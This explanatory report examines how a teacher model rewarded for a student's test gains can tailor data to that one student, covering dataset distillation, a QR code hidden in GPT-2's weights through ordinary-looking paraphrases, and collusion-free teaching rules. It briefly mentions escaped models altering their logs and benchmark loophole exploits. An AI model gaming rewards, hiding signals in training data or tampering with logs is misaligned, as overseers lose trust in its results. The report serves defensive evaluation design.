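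Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, now requires full logs for every successful attempt. A judge agent reads them all, and attempts that exploited a loophole score zero, though submitters can challenge the decision. NIST also recommends closing loopholes and giving agents clear rules, but says that no single fix suits every benchmark. The logs need protection too, because the escaped models' logs had been altered in the July 2026 incident. A developer should therefore record network traffic and file access from outside the agent's environment, where the agent can't edit the record.

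## When the data fit only one student

A teacher with no access to the test can still produce material that helps only the student whose scores determined its reward. A lesson changes the student's weights, and the change depends on their values before the lesson, the network's architecture (how its parts are arranged) and the optimiser.

Fitting a lesson to its student isn't wrong in itself. *Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017) describes an ideal teacher that knows the student's current weights w, its optimiser and its loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). This teacher picks examples that bring w closer to w*, the weights that solve the task. If g is the gradient of the student's loss on an example, a plain training step of size η leaves the squared distance to w* at

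‖w − w*‖² + η²‖g‖² − 2η g · (w − w*)

The second term penalises examples that would move the weights too far, and the third favours examples that would move them in the right direction. Both terms depend on w, so the best example for one student may be a poor one for another.

In this theory, the student ends up with the right weights. That is enough for the developer unless they also want to reuse the data on other models or want a teacher that is good at teaching in general.

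### Ten images that train one network

In *Dataset Distillation* (2018), Wang, Torralba and colleagues tried to replace the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a handful of synthetic ones. They started with random pixels and adjusted each one using meta-gradients. Three passes over ten images, one per digit, raised a small network's accuracy on real digits from 12.90% to 93.76%. Training on the full collection gives about 99%.

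The network's starting weights, θ₀, were known in advance. For a single training step, the method chooses the synthetic images x̃ and the learning rate η̃ to minimise

ℓ(x, θ₀ − η̃ ∇ℓ(x̃, θ₀))

where ℓ is the loss and x stands for the real images. The expression after the comma gives the student's weights after one step on the synthetic images, and the outer loss measures how badly that student does on the real ones. Nothing in this objective requires the synthetic images to look like digits, and they look like noise. Wang and colleagues explain that the images encode the starting weights as well as the digits, so they work poorly for a network that starts elsewhere.

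To make the images more widely useful, the researchers averaged the objective over many possible starting points, drawn from a distribution p:

E over θ₀ ~ p of ℓ(x, θ₀ − η̃ ∇ℓ(x̃, θ₀))

The new images showed recognisable digits, but students learned less from them. The table compares results on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Each synthetic set contains 100 images. For the last row, the researchers averaged all the real images in each category and reused the resulting ten images at every training step.

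| Training images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, known starting weights | 96.6% | 54.0% |
| Synthetic, unknown starting weights | 79.5% | 36.8% |
| Averages of real images | 77.1% | 22.3% |

On MNIST, most of the synthetic images' advantage over averaged real images came from knowing the student's starting weights. On CIFAR-10, the synthetic images kept a clear lead without that knowledge.

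A sealed test set would not have exposed the problem with the images made for known weights, because the student could recognise new digits after training on them. The images also contain some information about the subject. *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?* (2024) compared models trained on distilled images with models trained on real data but stopped early, and found that the two made similar predictions. The student's high score is therefore genuine, but it is poor evidence that the images would teach another student.

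*Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation* (Sucholutsky and Schonlau, 2019) extended the method to text. Its synthetic sentences are grids of numbers in the format a network uses internally for words, so a teacher that writes ordinary text could not produce them. With one type of network, unknown starting weights lowered accuracy by less than 2 points on three of four tasks. On the fourth, which sorts questions into 50 types, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 11.0%. Doubling the number of sentences to 1,000 raised it to 42.1%, compared with 67.4% for known weights.

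### Why a few examples cannot suit every starting point

Wang and colleagues worked out the limit exactly for a linear model, which multiplies each of its D inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Let X̃ be a table with M synthetic examples as its rows, and t̃ the list of their correct answers. With squared error as the loss, one training step gives

θ₁ = θ₀ − (η̃/M) X̃ᵀ(X̃θ₀ − t̃)

Collecting the terms that contain θ₀ gives

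θ₁ = (I − (η̃/M) X̃ᵀX̃) θ₀ + (η̃/M) X̃ᵀt̃

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any set of weights unchanged. Suppose the real data determine a single best set of weights, θ*. If one step is to reach θ* from every starting point, θ₁ can't depend on θ₀ at all. The bracket must therefore be zero:

(η̃/M) X̃ᵀX̃ = I

The identity matrix acts on D independent directions, while X̃ᵀX̃ can act on at most M, because it contains only M examples. The two sides can therefore be equal only if

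M ≥ D

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a linear model with one weight per pixel would need at least 784 synthetic examples if its starting point were unknown, but a single example is enough for one known starting point.

For example, suppose a student model has two inputs and starts with weights (0, 0), and the right weights are (3, 4). The teacher provides one example with inputs (3, 4) and the correct answer, 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25. With a learning rate of 0.04, one step moves the student's weights exactly to (3, 4).

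A second student that starts at (1, 0) ends at (3.64, 3.52) after the same step. It answers 25 on the teacher's example, but it answers 4 for inputs (4, −3), where the right answer is 0. The teacher's answer key is correct, so checking it would not reveal the problem. More steps on the same example wouldn't help either, because plain gradient descent moves a linear model's weights only in the directions given by its examples, and a single example gives only one direction.

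Neural networks aren't linear, so the bound is only a rough guide to how they behave. Their starting weights are also far from arbitrary. When Wang and colleagues used networks already trained on USPS, another collection of digits, 100 synthetic images brought them to 93.2% accuracy on MNIST with known weights and 92.7% with unknown ones. The gap was wider for networks trained on photographs of house numbers, which reached 96.2% with known weights and 85.2% with unknown ones.

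Similar starting points also help an attacker. In another experiment, the researchers made images that could corrupt a trained classifier: a single training step on them caused it to mistake one category for another. The attack worked on classifiers whose exact weights were not used to make the images.

Luo and Xu (2025), in *Utility Boundary of Dataset Distillation*, derived a more general rule that covers changes of architecture and optimiser as well. If synthetic data must work for N clearly different training set-ups, the error beyond an unavoidable minimum is roughly proportional to

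√(log N / k)

where k is the number of synthetic examples. Going from 2 set-ups to 16 multiplies log N by four, so it takes about four times as many examples to keep the same error. The proof assumes that training converges in a well-behaved way. In the experiments, the rule fitted most methods well on MNIST but explained less than half of the variation for two methods on a harder image collection.

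### Other architectures and optimisers

Synthetic images made using one pretrained vision model can fail to transfer to another. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann, 2025) used one of four such models to make one synthetic image for each of 100 categories. It then used the images to train a simple classifier on top of the same model or one of the other three.

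In one version of the method, classifiers averaged 68.6% accuracy on the model used to make the synthetic images and 33.3% on the others. One randomly chosen photograph per category gave 64.3%, so the synthetic images were slightly better than random photographs for their own model and far worse on average for the others.

This version left out augmentation, which means randomly flipping and cropping the images and adding noise while making them. With augmentation, accuracy rose to 87.2% on the original student and 77.8% on the other models. The original student improved too, presumably because the images had to work under small changes, so the method could no longer rely on fragile pixel patterns.

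Even the improved images worked better on some models than on others. Those made with the model CLIP gave 61.6% accuracy on another model, MoCo, about the same as random photographs. Cazenavette and colleagues found that images transferred better between models that represent pictures in similar ways. According to *DIVER* (2026), poor transfer between architectures is still a critical limitation of dataset distillation.

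The optimiser matters because the same gradient can produce different weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient g. Adam also divides by the recent typical size of that weight's gradients. Ignoring momentum, which carries over part of earlier updates, and following the version in *OPUS* (2026), a method for selecting training data, the change is proportional to

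−g / (√v + ε)

where v is a running average of g² and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose one weight consistently has a gradient of 0.001 and another a gradient of 1. SGD moves the second weight 1,000 times as far as the first, while Adam moves them about equally far. A faint but consistent pattern in the training text could therefore have a large effect on a student trained with Adam and almost none on one trained with SGD.

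For this reason, Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi argue in *OptiSelect* (2026) that the value of a training example depends on the optimiser. But in their experiments on language models with 124 million and 720 million weights, scoring examples by Adam-style updates worked best even when they trained the models with a different optimiser, Muon.

### A QR code in GPT-2's weights

Images are easy to fit to one network because pixels can take almost any value. Ordinary text gives a teacher much less freedom. The QR-code experiment by Thrush and colleagues is the clearest evidence that text can still be fitted to one network.

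The teacher was a Llama model with one billion weights, and the student was GPT-2. In each round, the teacher wrote four paraphrases for each of 24,576 Wikipedia articles, or 98,304 in total, none longer than 128 tokens. The software then trained GPT-2 on all of them in 96 ordinary steps of 1,024 paraphrases each. The target was a 21-by-21 patch of GPT-2's output weights, which convert the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. The loss was the average over the patch of

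ln(1 + e^(−20 · Y · ΔW))

Here ΔW is the change in a weight during training, and Y is +1 or −1 depending on the colour of the matching square in the QR code. The loss falls as the weights move in the directions the code requires. The software traced this loss back through all 96 steps and rewarded each paraphrase for how much it helped lower the loss.

After every round, the software discarded the trained GPT-2 and started again from the original weights. Over 200 rounds, the teacher therefore wrote nearly 20 million paraphrases for the same student, and anything useful it learned about those starting weights remained true throughout.

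After the student's final training run, the researchers coloured each square of the patch by whether its weight had risen or fallen, which produced a scannable QR code. Nobody could read the code without the original weights to compare against. The changes were also tiny, since 96 steps of Adam at the learning rate used could move each weight by no more than about 0.0005.

Thrush and colleagues ran the QR experiment only once because it required so much computation. One success shows that such text exists and that training can find it, but not how reliably the method works. In the smaller experiment, which drew the number 67 in a 6-by-7 patch, the first attempt with the best settings came close, and a second attempt with different articles was perfect.

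The smaller experiment is also the one in which teachers failed when their students trained with SGD instead of Adam. Those students used SGD in the final test too, so the comparison shows that SGD made the right text harder to find, but not whether text written for an Adam-trained student would fail on an SGD-trained one. The paper's proof that its rewards point the teacher in nearly the right direction covers only SGD, even though teachers failed with it.

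The paraphrases that drew the 67 still read like ordinary, somewhat clumsy encyclopedia text. They contained a hidden channel, a feature that carries information to the student but that a reader would not notice. In a related experiment, Thrush and colleagues rewarded a teacher for shrinking GPT-2's output weights overall, and its paraphrases turned into gibberish, which a quick reading would have caught.

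### Whether a teacher would find such a route unasked

Training on ordinary-looking text can change one model's weights in precise ways, but in the QR experiment the researchers asked for those changes. Rewarding a teacher for test scores favors a trick over a useful lesson only if the trick raises the score more or is easier to find.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to ordinary teaching. The teacher again received English Wikipedia articles to paraphrase, but its reward depended on how well a Llama student could predict story passages in another language. With Adam and meta-gradients, the teacher began writing stories and then switched to that language, although its prompt mentioned neither stories nor the language. It produced the obvious training data even though its reward was, in principle, precise enough to exploit the student's weights.

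Thrush and colleagues then trained two models on much more of each teacher's text. One was the Llama model used as the student, and the other was its base version, which had not been used in training the teacher. The table gives each model's perplexity on Spanish passages that had not been used for the reward. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts each next word, so lower is better.

| Training text | Original student | Base version |
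|---|---|---|
| None | 204.3 | 163.0 |
| From the untrained teacher | 218.4 | 144.8 |
| From the teacher trained with Adam | 31.1 | 20.2 |
| From the teacher trained with SGD | 53.6 | 33.6 |
| Real Spanish passages | 17.9 | 14.3 |

The Adam teacher's text helped both the original student and the base version, so its benefit didn't depend on one exact set of weights. But the two models are closely related, and the text might not help an unrelated model.

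The SGD teacher is more troubling, because it greatly improved both models' Spanish scores without writing in Spanish. The cause isn't clear, but the teacher's text may have trained the models to predict stories, since the Adam teacher also learned the style of the passages before their language. A developer who looked only at the scores would have assumed that the SGD teacher was writing Spanish lessons, and testing a second student from the same family would not have revealed the mistake.

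A teacher trained on a black-box reward seems much less likely to discover anything as precise as the QR code. Thrush and colleagues also rewarded a teacher for helping its student predict an arbitrary 32-character identifier. With meta-gradients and Adam, the teacher learned to write out the identifier in full. When the reward was only the trained student's score, the teacher never learned to write any part of the identifier more often. SOAR's reward is also the trained student's score. However, its developers wanted better mathematics, which a teacher can improve in many ways, whereas only one string matches the identifier.

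There is also direct evidence that text tailored to one student can help others. *Montessori-Instruct* (2024) describes a teacher tuned to the data preferences of a student with 1.1 billion weights. Four other models, each from a different developer and with seven to nine billion weights, improved more when trained on this teacher's text than on text from a standard method of generating training data. This is good evidence that tailoring doesn't always ruin data for other students, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit was lost when the text was used to train other models.

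The risk is therefore probably greatest when a teacher learns from meta-gradients through many steps of training, always with the same student. A developer could check this directly by training such a teacher on ordinary test scores, then training models from other families on its data. If only the original student improved, the developer would know that the teacher had fitted its data to that student instead of the subject.

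## Scoring the teacher on fresh, varied and multiple students

A teacher can tailor its data to one student only while that student stays the same, so developers defend against this by changing the student. They do so in four ways, each of which blocks a different exploit.

| Defence | What it blocks | What the teacher can still exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the student to the same saved weights | Luck or private codes carried over from earlier rounds | Any peculiarity of the saved weights |
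| Draw new random weights | Data fitted to one set of starting weights | The architecture, optimiser and length of training |
| Vary the architecture | Data fitted to one network design | Anything the designs have in common |
| Average over several students | Rewards that depend on one lucky training run | Anything the students have in common |

### Resetting a pretrained student

SOAR resets its student after every round that doesn't end in a promotion, so the student can't carry a lucky start, or a code it has picked up from the teacher, into the next round. But the teacher can still learn to exploit the saved weights, because they are fixed. This happened in the QR-code experiment, even though Thrush and colleagues reset GPT-2 after every round.

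Resetting the student every time also has a drawback, because a teacher trained only with beginners is never rewarded for helping more advanced students. When Sundaram and colleagues removed promotion from SOAR, so that every round began with the original model, the resulting teachers' questions helped new students less.

Giving the student new random weights would remove the fixed target, but this is practical only for small networks that can learn a task from scratch. A language model's abilities come from pretraining, so a copy with random weights would learn almost nothing from 64 mathematics questions. The developer of a system like SOAR can only switch to another pretrained model.

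SOAR tested its questions mainly by training new copies of the original model on them. Copies trained on the promoted questions solved 9.3 percentage points more of the hard MATH problems within 32 attempts than models trained directly on those problems. The promoted students from the original runs beat direct training by 8.5 points. On HARP, the gains were 4.2 and 3.6 points, respectively. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from the questions rather than from one student's lucky training history.

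The conclusion is reasonable, although the two groups were trained differently. The new students also practised on the real hard problems, while the promoted students had trained only on 128 to 256 of the teacher's questions. The new students' MATH results had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, so the 0.8-point difference between the groups means little. The more important result is that new students gained too, though each was only another copy of the same Llama model.

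### A new network every round

*Generative Teaching Networks* (Such, Rawal and colleagues, 2019) changed both the student's weights and its architecture in every round. The teacher is a network that turns random noise and a label, such as the digit 7, into a training image. The software draws a new student, trains it on these images for a few dozen steps, measures its error on real images, and then adjusts the teacher using meta-gradients.

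The students varied in size and starting weights, but they were all the same kind of network. For handwritten digits, each had two convolutional layers, which scan an image for small patterns. The software chose the number of pattern detectors at random, from 32 to 128 in the first layer and from 64 to 256 in the second. For the photographs in CIFAR-10, each student had five convolutional layers, also of random width.

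In a harder test, Such and colleagues used the teacher's images to train network designs that had played no part in training the teacher. They wanted a quick way to compare candidate networks, which are normally each trained on the real photographs for 100 epochs (passes through the data). They trained each candidate for 128 steps on the teacher's images and checked whether this ranked the candidates in the same order as the normal method. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.36. Among the half that the synthetic images ranked highest, it was 0.56, slightly better than the 0.52 from three epochs on real photographs, which took about nine times as much computation.

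The researchers then used the images to choose among 800 random designs. After full training on real photographs, the chosen network had an error rate of 3.84%, compared with 3.88% for a network chosen using real data. The search took 0.67 days on one graphics processor instead of 10 days. The difference in error is within the noise, and each search ran only once. The synthetic images were clearly useful for unfamiliar designs, but a correlation of 0.36 is weak. Some of the disagreement may come from the very short training and from images that suited certain designs better than others.

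Data that work on many networks can still be unreadable. The synthetic digits were often recognisable, but the synthetic CIFAR-10 images did not resemble anything in particular. Reading the data is therefore a separate check from testing them on another student.

Such and colleagues also tested whether the order of the examples matters. One teacher learned a set of 4,096 images that students saw in random order. Another learned 32 batches of 128 images, with only the order of the batches shuffled. A third controlled both the batches and their order, and its students did best. These students had random weights and architectures, so the benefit of a fixed order didn't depend on one particular network.

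A fixed order also lets the teacher overfit to that order, since an image could be useful only at step 20 of a 32-step course. Retraining a student on the same data in shuffled order would show how much the order matters. A drop in accuracy wouldn't prove that the teacher is gaming the reward, because sensible courses depend on order too.

Developers can test in a similar way whether a teacher works for only one length of training. Such and colleagues took a teacher that could generate unlimited images and trained students for more steps than the teacher had been trained for. The students' accuracy rose, so the teacher hadn't fitted its images to one training length.

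In another of their experiments, the students had to balance a simulated pole on a cart. Each student had new random weights but the same architecture, and the teacher's data trained them to near-perfect balance in a single step. Such and colleagues point out that they hadn't shown these data would work on a different architecture, which can't be tested by changing only the weights.

### How much accuracy is lost on another network

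Dataset distillation provides the most direct measurements, because researchers routinely make synthetic images with one network and train other networks on them. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten synthetic images per category, all made with a small network called ConvNet. The figures come from *Generative Dataset Distillation Based on Self-knowledge Distillation* (2025) and *Hyperbolic Dataset Distillation* (2025), which each compare a new method with older ones.

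| Method | ConvNet (original) | VGG11 | ResNet18 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTT | 64.3% | 50.3% | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| IDM | 53.0% | 47.8% | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| DM | 48.9% | 42.1% | 41.2% | 38.8% |

MTT designs images that move a network's weights along the path they would follow on real data. DM and IDM match the overall distribution of the real images, so they depend less on one network's weights. When the student changed from ConvNet to AlexNet, accuracy fell by 30 points with MTT's images and by about 8 points with IDM's. A developer who tested only on ConvNet would choose MTT, even though AlexNet performed far better when trained on IDM's images.

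Small gaps in such tables are unreliable. For another method, DSA, one of the two papers reports 42.8% accuracy on ResNet18 and the other reports 35.9%. The drops in accuracy also overstate how closely the images fit ConvNet if the other networks learn less from any 100 images. *Towards Mitigating Architecture Overfitting on Distilled Datasets* (2023) reports that a small network of the original design can learn more from distilled images than a larger network does. Training every network on 100 real photographs as well would show how much of each drop is due to the images' fit to ConvNet and how much to the network itself.

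Newer methods can make the images once and reuse them for many students. *Taming Diffusion for Dataset Distillation with High Representativeness* (2025) uses an image generator to produce ten images for each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet-1K. A separate network then labels each image with a probability for every category. The table has a column for each labelling network and a row for each student trained on the labelled images.

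| Student | ResNet-18 labels | EfficientNet-B0 labels | MobileNet-V2 labels | ShuffleNet-V2 labels | DeiT-Tiny labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 44.2% | 30.6% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 28.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 50.3% | 42.0% | 54.0% | 56.3% | 36.8% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 43.4% | 31.8% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 26.5% |

All three students did best with ShuffleNet-V2's labels, although ResNet-18 did almost as well with its own. EfficientNet-B0 learned far more from ShuffleNet-V2's labels than from its own. Which network produced the labels therefore mattered more than whether it matched the student. Similarly, in *HIERAMP* (2026), a MobileNet-V2 student reached 46.2% when paired with ResNet-18 and 45.8% when paired with another MobileNet-V2.

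The images are the same in every column, so the table shows that labels alone can change a student's accuracy a great deal. A developer who tests data on a new student should therefore keep the labels the same. The table can't show how well images fitted to one network would teach another. All three students are convolutional networks, and all three did worst with labels from DeiT-Tiny, the only transformer among the labelling networks. Without a transformer student, the table can't show whether those labels would have worked better for one.

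Researchers still treat transfer between architectures as an open problem. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) interprets good results on other architectures as a sign that the images contain information about the task rather than about one network. That inference is stronger when the second network is very different from the first. *Difficulty-Aware Statistical Matching for Dataset Distillation* (2026) includes a transformer student for this reason. *DIVER* takes images made with a ConvNet and tests them on five other architectures, including a transformer. It also proposes reworking the finished images, which improved transfer for every method tested, though sometimes only slightly.

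Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Boosting the Cross-Architecture Generalization of Dataset Distillation through an Empirical Study* that synthetic data work better for networks similar to the one that produced them. Instead of changing the data, they let new students learn from the original student's internal features as well. This can make existing data more useful, but it would spoil a test of the teacher, because the new student would be learning from the original student too.

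### What a pool of networks adds

If data made with one student network suit that network too closely, the developer can use several networks to make the data. Medvedev and D'yakonov (2020), in *New Properties of the Data Distillation Method When Working With Tabular Data*, tried this on a toy problem, separating two classes of points on a plane. Using more students with the same architecture made no noticeable difference. Using three architectures together, with one, two and four layers, produced data that trained the two-layer network to 97.0% accuracy and the four-layer network to 98.6%.

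Those results used an ordinary schedule of learning rates. The method can also learn the rates as well as the data, and Medvedev and D'yakonov suspected that the learned rates caused some of the poor transfer. Transfer was worst when a four-layer network trained on data made for a two-layer one. Switching to the ordinary schedule in that case gave better accuracy than using data made for the four-layer network. When a developer tests data on another student, it is therefore worth using settings that suit that student.

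A varied pool can also make the teacher's task too hard. In *Improve Cross-Architecture Generalization on Dataset Distillation*, Zhou, Zhong and Chen (2024) first drew one of four quite different networks with equal probability at each step. With one image per category, students trained on the resulting images scored between about 10% and 14% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. They explain that the best images for one network may be very different from those for another, so the optimisation never converges.

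They then used the original ConvNet 90% of the time and slightly altered ConvNets for the rest. With ten images per category, this raised AlexNet's accuracy from 21.8% to 23.7% but lowered ResNet18's from 15.4% to 15.2%. The original ConvNet scored 44.4% on images made without the altered ConvNets, so adding them recovered almost none of the accuracy lost in switching to a different network.

*Dataset Distillation via Committee Voting* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) had much more success with five established image networks. Each update to the images uses two randomly chosen networks and gives more weight to the one whose data had taught a test student better. As the committee grew from one network to five, a ResNet-18 student's accuracy rose from 43.1% to 49.5% on ImageNet-1K and from 56.7% to 61.8% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories.

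Networks outside the committee also improved. Swin-Tiny, a transformer, rose from 28.3% to 39.2%, although every committee member was convolutional. This is better evidence than the ResNet-18 result that the data had become more widely useful.

Part of the gain may have come from better labels. The committee also labels each image with a probability for every category, so the students learned from five networks' predictions as well as from the images. ResNet-18 itself learned more from the committee's data than from data it had produced alone. If the committee had helped mainly by removing a close fit to ResNet-18, ResNet-18's score should have fallen.

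Preparing the committee means training the five networks and measuring how well each one's data works for teaching. This took 84.7 hours on ImageNet-1K, though the developer can reuse the results. A language-model developer could skip the training by using public models, but would still have to run every student in the pool.

### How many students to average

SOAR trains four students on each dataset and averages their gains. If r students come from the same pretrained model and answer the same questions, the error in their average gain has

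variance = σ_f² + σ_q² + σ_t² / r

As before, σ_t comes from randomness in training and σ_q from the choice of questions. The new term, σ_f, comes from how well the dataset happens to suit that pretrained model. Only the last term shrinks as r grows.

Suppose σ_t is 3 points, σ_q is 1.5 and σ_f is 2. The table shows the standard error for a teacher that writes four datasets per round, as SOAR's teacher does.

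| Students per dataset | Training runs per round | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.9 points |
| 4 from one model family | 16 | 2.9 points |
| 16 from one model family | 64 | 2.6 points |
| 1 from each of 4 families | 16 | 2.3 points |

With one family, the error can't fall below 2.5 points however many students the developer trains. Four families do better than that with 16 training runs, because their peculiarities partly cancel. This assumes that the peculiarities are unrelated, which is optimistic for language models that learned from much of the same web text. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the error for four families with four training runs in total is 2.6 points, about the same as for 16 students from one family.

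The formula also understates the difference over a whole run. Luck tends to cancel out between rounds, but a pretrained model's peculiarities stay the same, so the teacher can learn to exploit them. Adding more copies of that model won't help, because the reward will be inflated for all of them.

The right number of students depends on how much their scores vary. *Accelerating Large-Scale Dataset Distillation via Exploration–Exploitation Optimization* (Alahmadi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained five networks with different random weights on its finished ImageNet-1K data. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, so one student would have been enough. Reinforcement learning on a few dozen questions is much noisier, so a developer should measure the spread in a few early rounds before fixing r.

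### Rewarding the average or the worst student

Averaging the teacher's reward over students from different model families reduces the reward for exploiting one family, but a trick may still score higher than a sound lesson. Suppose a trick raises one student's score by 12 points and does nothing for three others, while a sound lesson raises all four by 2 points. The trick's average reward is 3 and the lesson's is 2. With k students, a trick that works on only one of them scores higher than a lesson that helps them all equally if it raises that student's score by more than k times as much as the lesson does.

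Rewarding the teacher for the smallest gain would reverse the result, because the trick would earn 0 and the lesson 2. But the smallest gain is noisier than the average. If each of four students' gains has an independent error of 2 points, the average has an error of 1 point and the smallest gain has an error of about 1.4. A student that can't learn the subject would also keep the reward near zero whatever the teacher wrote.

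A compromise is to average the two smallest gains out of four. The trick would still earn nothing, and one student that can't improve couldn't cancel the whole reward. None of these systems trains its teacher on the worst student's gain, so the case for doing so is based on arithmetic rather than experiments.

Cui and colleagues instead gave more weight to the networks whose data was best for teaching. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-1K from 48.2% with equal weights to 49.5%. The weighting suited their purpose, but a teacher trained on a reward weighted this way would gain more by specialising in the favoured students.

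### Keeping some model families for testing

A teacher can also fit its data to the whole pool of students, so the developer needs to hold out at least one model family and never use it to compute the reward or choose between teachers.

The test family should come from a different developer and have different pretraining data. A base model and its instruction-tuned version are too closely related to count as separate families. Even a test on a distant family shows only whether the lesson transfers, not whether hidden traits also cross between families.

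Testing the teacher on a new student takes little computation compared with training the teacher. In SOAR, training one new student for evaluation took about 12 hours on eight GPUs, while a full run took 48 to 60 hours on 32. One test student of similar size would therefore add about 5 or 6% to the total computation.

The developer should also filter the problems again for each test model. SOAR selected problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct couldn't solve, but a model from another family may solve many of them without help. The developer should then train one copy of the test model on the trained teacher's questions and another on an untrained teacher's. If neither copy improves, the test model may learn poorly from this kind of practice. If both improve equally, the teacher's training has added nothing for that family.

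## Formal rules against prearranged codes

Data can also fail on a new student because the teacher and the original student share a code, which neural networks can learn just by training together. Researchers in machine teaching, the mathematical study of how few examples a teacher needs, have proposed rules against such codes since the early 1990s. Their learners are far simpler than a language model, so researchers can define the difference between a lesson and a code exactly.

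In this theory, a concept is a rule that labels every item positive or negative, so a list of its positive items fully describes it. A labelled example is one item with its correct label, and it fits any concept that gives the item the same label. The teacher and the learner (the theory's word for the student) both know which concepts are possible, but only the teacher knows which one is the target. The teacher supplies a set of labelled examples, and the learner then names a concept.

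Take two concepts over three items:

A = {x₁, x₂}

B = {x₁, x₂, x₃}

An honest teacher would show x₃, the only item on which A and B differ. But suppose the teacher and learner have agreed that a positive x₁ means A and a positive x₂ means B. With this coding trick, the learner names the right concept every time, although both examples fit both concepts and so are evidence for neither. *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) describes the general version, in which the pair numbers the items and the concepts and uses item j to teach concept j.

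### Counting the examples an honest teacher needs

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, ruled out codes by requiring the teacher to succeed with every learner whose answer fits the examples. A teacher can't have a private agreement with all of them, so its examples must exclude every concept except the target. The teaching dimension is the number of examples this takes for the hardest concept:

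TD = max over concepts C of (size of the smallest set of examples that fits only C)

The teaching dimension is 1 for A and B, because x₃ alone distinguishes them, but it can be large even for simple classes. Suppose there are 100 items and 101 possible concepts. Each of the first 100 concepts has a different item as its only positive, and the last, the empty concept, has no positive items. One positive example identifies any of the first 100. Identifying the empty concept takes all 100 negative examples, because any item the teacher leaves out could still be positive.

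Yet a learner that knows its teacher is trying to help could identify the empty concept from a single negative example, because the teacher would have shown a positive item if there were one. In another example from Zilles and colleagues, the concept depends on four yes-or-no features, and the teacher shows two positive items, 0100 and 0111. Most people would guess that the first feature must be 0 and the second must be 1, since a helpful teacher would have varied those features if they didn't matter. Learners that reason this way need two examples for any concept of this type, while the teaching dimension is 16.

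These inferences, like a code, depend on how the teacher chose its examples, but they seem like reasonable cooperation. Theorists so wanted a weaker rule that allowed such inferences but still blocked the agreement about x₁ and x₂.

### The superset rule and the no-clash condition

The most widely used rule comes from Goldman and Mathias's *Teaching a Smarter Learner* (a 1993 report, published as an article in 1996). The teacher must choose examples that fit the target, and the learner must still name the target if someone adds more examples that fit it. The teacher and learner therefore can't use the absence of particular examples as a code, because someone else might add them.

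The code for A and B breaks this rule. The teacher shows a positive x₁ if the target is A and a positive x₂ if it is B. In either case, someone can add the other positive example, which is also correct, and the learner must still name the target. The learner then has the same two examples for both targets, but would have to answer A in one case and B in the other. The learner that names the empty concept after one negative example avoids this conflict, because every further correct example is also negative.

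Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019), in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, turned this argument into a condition on the teacher alone. Let T(C) be the examples the teacher uses for concept C, and L(S) the concept the learner names after seeing the set S. Suppose that concepts C and D both fit all the examples in T(C) and T(D). The superset rule then gives

C = L(T(C)) = L(T(C) ∪ T(D)) = L(T(D)) = D

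So C and D must be the same concept. Under the rule, two different concepts can never each fit the other's teaching examples, which is called the no-clash condition. A and B violate it because A fits a positive x₂ and B fits a positive x₁.

The condition is also sufficient. If a teacher has no clashes, the learner can look for a concept that fits every example it has seen and whose teaching examples are all among them. Two such concepts would clash, so there is never more than one, and adding correct examples can't change the answer.

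One change removes the clash between A and B. If the teacher shows a negative x₃ for A, it can keep using a positive x₂ for B, because B doesn't fit a negative x₃. The learner treats B as the default. A teacher can therefore obey the rule while using some examples that aren't evidence on their own.

The no-clash dimension is the number of examples that the best clash-free teacher needs for its hardest concept. Kirkpatrick and colleagues call their model optimal because no teaching method that obeys the superset rule can need fewer examples in the worst case, whatever the concepts. Optimal here refers only to the number of examples, so a method can be optimal even if an outsider would learn little from it.

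One of their examples has four items, 0 to 3, and four concepts arranged in a ring: {0, 1}, {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 0}. The teacher shows the first item of each pair as a positive example. A positive 0 fits both {0, 1} and {3, 0}, but the teacher's example for {3, 0} is a positive 3, which doesn't fit {0, 1}. No two concepts clash, so the no-clash dimension is 1. The teaching dimension is 2, because any single example fits two of the four concepts.

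### Codes that obey the rule

The ring also exposes a weakness in the superset rule. Fallat, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *On Batch Teaching Without Collusion*, point out that the teacher could instead show the second item of each pair. A positive 2 would then mean {1, 2} instead of {2, 3}, so the teacher and student have to agree beforehand on which item to show. They propose a stronger rule that also forbids any set of messages that another teacher could use with the meanings rearranged. Under this rule, teaching the ring takes two examples again.

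Another of their results allows something much closer to cheating. Suppose two items are unrelated, so that any combination of labels is possible. The teacher can still convey both labels with one example:

| Positive items | Teacher shows |
|---|---|
| Neither | x₁ is negative |
| Only x₁ | x₂ is negative |
| Only x₂ | x₂ is positive |
| Both | x₁ is positive |

The example gives one label openly, and the choice of item reveals the other. No two rows clash, so the code satisfies the superset rule. A teacher could divide 1,000 unrelated items into 500 pairs and convey all 1,000 labels with 500 examples, but the stronger rule blocks this.

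*Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching* (Simon, 2022) found an even larger gap between the two rules. Its example uses a tournament in which every player plays every other player once. Each concept consists of one player and everyone that player beat, and the teacher shows only that player. Two concepts could clash only if each player had beaten the other, which is impossible, so one example is always enough.

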